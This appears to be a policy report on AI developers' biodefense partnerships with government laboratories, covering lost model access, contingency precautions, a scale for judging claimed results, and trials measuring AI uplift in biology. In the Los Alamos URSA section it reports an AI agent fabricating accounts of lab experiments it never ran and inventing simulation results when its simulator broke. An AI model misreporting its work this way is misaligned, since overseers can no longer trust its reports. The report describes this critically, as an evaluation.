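The accounts from Anthropic, Reuters and Semafor name no national laboratory or biodefense team that lost access in June. The timing makes a serious loss unlikely. When Anthropic launched the models on June 9, it planned to open Mythos 5 to selected biology researchers "in the coming weeks". The order came three days later, probably before any outside biologist had received a version with the biological safeguards removed.

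Losing Fable 5 would mainly have affected a team's programming and general document work, because the older model that already answered most of the team's biology questions stayed online.

The clearest case of a public body losing access to Mythos 5 is the NSA, parts of which lost it after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). Being an American national security agency evidently did not guarantee access.

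The order may also have delayed Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which enrolled its first participants up to 11 weeks after the launch. Anthropic may have spent some of that time negotiating with the government, but building a vetting program takes time anyway.

A similar order would do more damage now that Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted life scientists, who would lose more than programming help.

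### Slower ways to lose a model

New model versions can arrive late. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Kate Koren, a CSIS analyst and former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the approved list was a practical interim step but did not settle how companies could widely release updated models. A biodefense team that plans a project around an announced model should therefore be able to start with the previous version.

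Old versions can also disappear, because a developer has little reason to keep running a model that few customers use. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about eight months, with two versions in between. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as the preview, but a team that has checked a method on one version can't assume the next will give equally reliable answers.

A change in price can end access for a team with a fixed budget. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks, through June 22, and charge for use after that. The shutdown came on the fourth day. When Fable returned, subscribers got one more week, capped at half their usual weekly limit. The British lab could face a larger version of this problem if its credits expire during a long project or while the model is unavailable.

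Developers can also suspend a model themselves after a safety incident. If the suspension covers only the model's use of tools, scientists could still ask it questions, but it could no longer run their software or operate laboratory instruments. An agency should find out which of its tasks depend on the model's use of tools before an emergency.

Budget cuts at the agency itself can have the same effect. An agency that loses the analysts who check the model's answers, or the laboratory that tests the model's designs, may keep its accounts but get little use from them.

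### An outbreak team without its model

Suppose a public health team is five days into an outbreak of an unfamiliar virus. A restricted model summarizes the 300 reports the team receives each day from clinics, in several languages, and an analyst checks the summaries. The model also ranks candidate antibodies and writes programs to compare virus genomes. On Friday evening, the supplier turns the model off for two weeks.

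The finished programs keep running on the team's own computers, and the laboratory can continue testing the antibodies it has already ordered. The immediate problem is reading the incoming reports. If four people each read 40 a day, they will finish 2,240 in two weeks, while 4,200 arrive. Almost half will go unread, and one of those may contain the first sign that the virus has reached another city.

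An older model could summarize the reports by Saturday morning if the team has already tested it on similar reports. Its biological safeguards should seldom block this work. Antibody ranking is harder to move to the older model, which may refuse until the developer approves the team for that model too. The team could keep both jobs going by getting that approval before an outbreak.

### What a buyer can arrange in advance

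The table compares the main precautions against the two kinds of government order seen in 2026.

| Precaution | Order to drop one supplier, as in February | Order covering new models, as in June | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | No help | Works, since Anthropic's other models stayed on | Weaker results; separate approval for restricted biology |
| Second supplier | Works | Probably works, at least with the supplier's older models | Another contract, another vetting process and regular tests |
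| Developer's weights on the laboratory's own machine | No help, because the order covers the technology wherever it runs | May work for US citizens, depending on the license and the order | Computers, security staff and a model that goes out of date |
| Open-weight model, downloaded in advance | Works | Works, unless the order covers it too | Computers, weaker results and safeguards that the laboratory must supply |
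| Notice period in the contract | No help | No help, because the order took effect immediately | A higher price or concessions elsewhere |

For most teams, an older model from the same supplier is the cheapest protection against an order like June's. A second supplier is the best protection against one like February's, but only if the team has already passed that supplier's vetting. Keeping instructions, test questions and results in ordinary files outside either company's service also lets staff move them quickly.

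A laboratory with two American suppliers could still lose access to both if the government restricts them. On June 26, Mythos 5 was available only to approved institutions and GPT-5.6 only to a small group. A laboratory can keep using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because no company can switch off a copy the laboratory already holds. But some of these models come from China, and an agency might not allow them on its systems. China's GLM-5.2 readily answers sensitive biological questions, which could suit a vetted vaccine team, but the team would have to check the answers itself.

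A local copy of a developer's model, like the one on Venado, protects mainly against a failed connection or a supplier that ends its service. It would still be subject to an order from the laboratory's own government. The cost is easiest to justify for classified work, where the laboratory needs an isolated machine anyway.

Notice periods help more with the slower causes of lost access. An agency could ask for several months' warning before the developer retires a model or raises its price, and for time to test the replacement while the old version still runs. It could also ask the developer to extend any credits by the length of a shutdown. OpenAI's standard terms for trusted access favor the company, so an agency would have to negotiate these clauses.

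Knowing each user's nationality could also help. Anthropic shut out American users in June because it couldn't separate them from foreign ones. A laboratory that has already verified its staff could ask for a separate account for US citizens, which the developer might be able to keep open under a similar order. The team's foreign scientists would still lose access when their knowledge may be most needed, and a separate account would not help an agency abroad.

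A team can test its arrangements by turning off its main model for a day every few months. Some work will be slower that day, but the team will learn whether its accounts with the second supplier still work, which programs use the main model without anyone remembering that they do, and whether enough staff can still do the urgent tasks by hand.

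## Judging what the partnerships have produced

An agency needs to know what a model contributes before it can decide whether second suppliers, spare models and practice days are worth the money. There is little public evidence on this. Most announcements show that a laboratory has received a model, but not what the laboratory has achieved with it.

### A scale for claimed results

A claim of success can mean anything from new user accounts to a vaccine that works. The claims made so far fit into six levels.

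| Level | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Access granted | Named users have accounts or a copy of the model | A statement from the developer or the users |
| Regular use | Staff rely on the model for real work | Counts of users and tasks from the laboratory's own records |
| Research output | The work has led to a paper, design or program | The paper, design or program itself |
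| Result confirmed in the laboratory | A physical experiment has borne out the work | Measurements, including the failures |
| Tool in service | An agency or company depends on the tool in its routine operations | Performance records from daily use |
| Better health or security outcome | Officials caught a threat sooner, or fewer people fell ill, than would have happened otherwise | A comparison with similar cases where nobody used the model |

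A plan to use a model doesn't reach even the lowest level of the scale. A project can also skip a level, since software that screens DNA orders may enter service without anyone publishing a paper about it. Reaching a high level doesn't establish that the result depended on the model. If a project produced an antibody, for example, a team with good chemists and a supercomputer might have found it without the model.

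Claims tend to move up this scale as people retell them. When OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, it quoted Gary Abel of Fourth Eon, who was "excited to test" GPT-Rosalind. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, citing OpenAI, reported that Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, another DNA-screening group, were already using it. OpenAI said it was extending access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), while *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reported that CEPI was applying the model to vaccine development. The reporters may have known more than OpenAI published, but neither gives a figure. Someone judging a partnership should rely on the partner's own words where they exist.

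### Research at Los Alamos

Los Alamos has published the most for outsiders to examine. *URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that the laboratory built on OpenAI models. The agent combines several smaller agents that plan a project, search the web, propose and criticize hypotheses, and write and run code.

In the main test, URSA designed a fuel capsule for a fusion experiment by choosing the thickness of five layers, and a simulation calculated how many neutrons each design would release. URSA found near-optimal designs in fewer than 10 simulations. Bayesian optimization, the usual method, which uses statistics on earlier results to choose each new design, needed 47 simulations in the best of four attempts that began with 10 random designs. An attempt that began with 50 needed 65 by the team's count, although the paper's figures of 50 initial and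 18 further simulations add up to 68.

This is a real research output with a comparison, which is more than most partners offer. But the team ran URSA on the problem only three times, with different models or instructions, and nobody built a capsule. The comparison also favored URSA, because its instructions included a published paper on similar capsules and the yield URSA should be able to reach, while the statistical method started from random designs. Comparing URSA with a physicist who had read the same paper would have been a harder test.

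The failures in the paper's appendix are at least as useful to a biodefense team. When the researchers asked URSA to find alloys for very low temperatures, its output described forging, welding and testing metal samples, although it had no laboratory. These false reports continued after the researchers specified that it could not do physical experiments. In another case, the link to the fusion simulator was broken, and URSA produced fabricated results with a plausible curve of improvement. Grosskopf and colleagues recommend recording an agent's actions independently of the model. A team using such an agent to rank antibodies would need those records and would have to test the antibodies in a laboratory before relying on the ranking.

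It is unclear whether URSA is connected to the Venado agreement. The paper came out in June 2025, two months before Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on Venado. Other early work with frontier models also involves fusion. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), researchers used the model to help set up a simplified simulation of burning fuel, and *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes agents that run fusion simulations and suggest better designs. One likely reason is that physicists can check a design by simulation within hours or days, while biologists usually have to wait for cells to grow.

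The evidence on the Venado installation itself consists of official statements. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports hundreds of applications, which supports a claim of regular use. In NNSA's version of the announcement, the agency's acting head, Teresa Robbins, mentions analyzing diagnostic data, optimizing experimental designs and improving facility operations. None of these is specifically biological, and neither the laboratory's text nor NNSA's includes a result. OpenAI's Kevin Weil predicted that work that once took years "could happen in months".

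The laboratory's one published biological study with an OpenAI model, the ten-person pilot, shows why laboratory confirmation should be a separate level. Romero-Severson and colleagues found no proinsulin in samples from two people who had finished the task, one in each group.

The press summary of the pilot claimed more than the data supported. In July 2025, five months before the paper, Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote, without giving numbers, that the findings showed ways AI can raise novices' skills and that participants had learned to produce and purify insulin. The paper reports that participants made proinsulin and did not purify it, and it is more cautious about uplift. Because the pilot measured a risk, it provides little evidence of what Los Alamos biologists gain from having the model.

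### The users of GPT-Rosalind

Lawrence Livermore is the partner most likely to produce a result with a medical countermeasure, because it can simulate a design and then test it. So far the public account of its work with GPT-Rosalind is a press statement. Shankar Sundaram, who directs the laboratory's Bioresilience Incubator, told OpenAI that his program is "examining" how AI tools can help scientists interpret data, identify stronger candidates, and connect design, simulation and experiment more efficiently. He gives no number of candidates, comparison or date. Candidate strength and efficiency would be easy to measure, for example by the share of designs that bind to their target and the number of days between a design and its test result. An antibody from Livermore's older GUIDE program would count as evidence for GPT-Rosalind only if the team could show what the model added.

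The enzyme screening at Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory was only a plan when OpenAI described it.

CEPI faced the most urgent test. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an emergency on May 17, 2026, and no licensed vaccine existed for the Bundibugyo strain behind it, as Buntz notes. OpenAI announced CEPI's access to GPT-Rosalind 12 days later. CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a threat, a period that ended on August 25 if counted from the WHO declaration. Whether a vaccine is ready by such a date would reveal little about GPT-Rosalind, because the timing also depends on manufacturing, clinical trials and money. CEPI could learn more by recording which decisions the model changed, such as which vaccine design to test first, and checking later whether they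 were right.

Fourth Eon and SecureDNA have the easiest claims to test. An evaluator could assemble DNA sequences whose function is known, run them through the screening software with and without GPT-Rosalind, and count the dangerous sequences it missed and the harmless ones it flagged. This might take days. NIST's planned tests of screening software under the new federal policy could supply independent scores, if the agency gets funding for them and publishes the results. For now, OpenAI's announcement and The Decoder's article contain no figures for either group.

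The assessment below relies on the more visible evidence, so it may miss little-noticed results that these partners have since reported in a journal or on their own websites.

| Partner and model | Highest level with public support | Who reported it | Biological result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, o3 on Venado | Regular use | Los Alamos National Laboratory; NNSA | None reported |
| Los Alamos, URSA on OpenAI models | Research output | Grosskopf and colleagues | None; the main test was in fusion |
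| Los Alamos, pilot with ChatGPT o1 | Result confirmed in the laboratory, as a safety test | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Protein confirmed for 3 of 5 with the model and 2 of 5 without |
| Livermore, GPT-Rosalind | Access granted, with early exploration | OpenAI, quoting Livermore | None reported |
| Livermore, Claude | Access granted | Anthropic | None reported |
| Sandia, its own ChatGPT | Access granted | Sandia | None reported |
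| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, GPT-Rosalind | Access at most; integration planned | OpenAI | None reported |
| CEPI, GPT-Rosalind | Access granted | OpenAI | None reported |
| Fourth Eon, GPT-Rosalind | Access granted, with a test planned | OpenAI, quoting Fourth Eon | None reported |
| SecureDNA, GPT-Rosalind | Regular use, on one press report | The Decoder | None reported |
| NNSA and Anthropic, nuclear classifier | Tool in service | Anthropic | None; it concerns nuclear weapons |
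| Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab | Below the scale; announced only | Cabinet Office | None yet |

None of the partners on this list claims to have improved a health or security outcome, and it would be hard to prove that one had. The White House's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut $356 million from ASPR, the federal preparedness office, and eliminate its Hospital Preparedness Program, according to Buntz. If Congress agreed, patients could fare worse in the next outbreak even if a model had helped scientists find a treatment sooner. It therefore makes more sense to judge a partnership by the work it directly affects.

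### Company results outside government

Companies working without a biodefense agency have reported the most impressive laboratory results. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an automated laboratory driven by GPT-5 had cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis by about 40 percent. This technique makes proteins in a tube using machinery taken from cells, and would suit a team that needs to test many designs quickly.

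Buntz calls this OpenAI's most concrete public laboratory result up to that point, but notes that the model worked alongside robots, people who prepared samples, and access to scientific literature. The 40 percent therefore measures the whole setup. An experimenter could isolate the model's share by having the same robots run the same number of experiments while a standard statistical method chose the recipes, much as Los Alamos did in its fusion test. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites the underlying paper, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, as a preprint, meaning it was posted before a journal had accepted it.

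OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a molecular cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. In molecular cloning, researchers insert a piece of DNA into a carrier and have bacteria copy it. A gain of this size in one step may not speed up a whole project much. If cloning takes 3 days of a 60-day search for an antibody, making it instantaneous would shorten the search by 5 percent.

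Anthropic's protein binders, nearly half of which worked in outside tests, belong in the same category. All three results make it more plausible that a national laboratory could benefit, since they involve physical experiments of a kind countermeasure teams do. But the companies chose the problems and reported the outcomes, and they have little reason to publicize their models' failures. A government partner can't count these results as its own until its staff have gotten similar results on their own targets.

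### What a fair test looks like

Active Site's trial with 153 novices is the best public example of a careful test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports it in full. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants used harmless materials in a real laboratory to work on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right chemicals from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so refusals by those filters can't explain the outcome.

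The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five without them (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order. With so few successes, the statistical range was wide, compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate to about a quarter to models raising it 2.6-fold.

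Other measures were more favorable. In cell culture, 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They made that calculation after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

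A biodefense partnership could copy most of the trial's method. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the people judging them did not know who had used a model. When the team found that its standard for virus production was too strict for the materials supplied, it lowered the standard to a fifth of the original before learning which participants were in which group, and it disclosed the change. An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design, and an agency could accept a developer's money on the same terms.

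The main question for a partnership is usually whether the restricted model helps more than the public one, because that is the benefit to weigh against the risk of loosening the safeguards. Comparing the restricted model with no model at all wouldn't show this. Ideally, one group would have the usual tools, a second would have those tools and the public model, and a third would have those tools and the restricted model. It would also be better to randomize whole teams or projects rather than individuals, because people who work together share tips.

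Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Those who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture. A laboratory that reports satisfied staff or a rising number of questions has therefore shown only that its staff use the models regularly.

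### Why the trial says little about experts

The trial's participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and four in five were undergraduates. In the DNA assembly task, models often gave them a wrong DNA sequence or recommended the wrong reagent, and they had little experience to help them notice. An experienced virologist might catch the mistake at once and use the rest of the answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference in experience may explain why other studies of trained researchers have found larger benefits.

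Experts could also gain less. They already know how to grow cells, the task where models seemed to help novices most. They are more likely to be slowed down by choosing among hundreds of candidates or waiting for test results. The trial measured how well people carried out established procedures, not how well they made discoveries, so it doesn't show whether a vaccine designer would benefit more or less than a novice.

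The trial also used older models. For most of it, participants had Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. A team with GPT-Rosalind or Mythos 5.2 has a much stronger tool. Los Alamos may be a partial exception if Venado still runs o3, but the users there are professional scientists. No one appears to have published a randomized trial of experts doing laboratory work with current models, which would be the closest evidence.

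### How many projects a test needs

Consider an agency that wants to know whether a model raises the share of countermeasure projects that produce a confirmed candidate from 30 percent to 50 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference that isn't real (the significance level) and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the power). A standard approximation for the number of projects in each group is:

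n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power. With success rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04, or about 90 projects in each group and 180 in all. The number depends heavily on how large an improvement the agency expects.

| Rise in success rate | Projects needed in each group |
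|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | About 350 |
| 30% to 50% | About 90 |
| 30% to 60% | About 40 |
| 30% to 70% | About 20 |

A laboratory that starts 12 such projects a year would need 15 years to reach 180, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Fifteen laboratories using the same test could reach that number in about a year. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest that a consortium could run studies of novices.

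The number of people a trial needs depends on the starting success rate as well as the size of the improvement. Hong and colleagues calculated that about 75 people in each group would be enough, because they expected 19 percent to finish the core tasks without a model and 40 percent with one. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12 percent without a model and 27 percent with one. The actual rates were far lower. At a starting rate of 6.6 percent, detecting even a doubling would have taken about 350 people in each group with their standards of 90 percent power and a test for improvement only. An agency can avoid overestimating the starting rate by checking its records to see how often comparable projects succeeded before it had the model.

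### What a smaller program can measure

Time is often a more practical measure than success or failure. A team could count the days from choosing a target to finding the first candidate that passes an agreed laboratory test. If projects usually take 60 days, give or take 20, and the team expects the model to save 20 days, a comparison needs only 16 or 17 projects in each group. Detecting a saving of 10 days would take more than 60 projects in each group. The trial offers some support for measuring time. Novices with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and this difference was statistically significant, while the difference in success rates was not.

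Comparisons of speed should measure the time to a confirmed result. In the DNA assembly task, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the other group, but they asked for the correct materials no more often. Projects that never find a candidate should stay in the comparison as unfinished, since dropping them would make a method that often fails look fast.

A laboratory with a single project can compare methods within that project. Livermore, for example, could have GPT-Rosalind choose 50 antibody designs for a target and have its existing software choose another 50. Technicians would then test all 100 without knowing which method chose each design. The result would apply only to that target, but repeating the comparison on each new target would gradually show whether any advantage holds.

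Refusals take even less work to study. A team could put the same 200 real questions to the public and restricted models and compare the refusals. This needs no bench work and might take a week. If the public model answers nearly everything, the team has little reason to take on the extra vetting.

Public health agencies could test a model on past outbreaks by giving it the original reports in order and noting when it flags an outbreak. They would have to choose outbreaks that happened after the model's training ended. Otherwise the model might recognize the early reports of a famous epidemic and appear to have predicted it.

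Developers could help by deciding at random who gets access first. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for eligible university laboratories. If more laboratories qualify than OpenAI can take on at once, it could fill the first places by lottery. Those not drawn would only have to wait, and in the meantime they would form a fair comparison group at almost no cost.

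### Why results may be missing

The lack of reported biological results has several possible explanations, and they imply different decisions about whether to continue.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Unclassified partners publish while classified ones stay silent | A cleared auditor's review, or an unclassified count of confirmed results |
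| Too little time | Study plans and interim counts, with projects still under way | The dates when access began and when the first tests are due |
| No effect | Finished projects that were no faster or better, or teams that stop using the model | A complete list of projects, failures included, beside a comparison group |
| No measurement | User numbers and praise, but no record of earlier performance | Data on how long comparable work took before the model arrived |

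The Rosalind partners have probably not had time to publish results. The Los Alamos pilot was small, yet its paper appeared 17 months after the pilot was announced. At that pace, a study that began when OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026 would be published in October 2027. Partners that are measuring anything should already be able to publish a study plan, which would show agencies before then whether evidence is on the way.

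Secrecy probably explains part of the silence about Venado, which is on a classified network, but it can't explain silence from CEPI or a university. Companies such as Fourth Eon may have commercial reasons to keep details private, but those would rarely stop them from publishing an error rate.

The lack of public reports on Livermore's use of Claude is harder to explain by secrecy or newness, since the work is unclassified and the laboratory-wide service began in July 2025. The Energy Department's contract review may have interrupted the service, however. Claude may also have helped in ways that scientists seldom credit in a paper, such as fixing code. A survey of the laboratory's project leaders, together with the audit logs, could show whether Claude has been useful without being credited or has gone unused.

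A finding that a model made no difference is the least likely to be disclosed voluntarily, because neither the laboratory nor the developer gains by announcing it. Active Site's trial shows that a disappointing result can reach the public when researchers have committed to a measure in advance. An agency that doesn't want to rely on OpenAI's promise to share findings can have both parties register each project, its main measure and its expected end date with someone independent before the work begins. The agency's sponsors will then at least know what to ask about if a project's results never appear.
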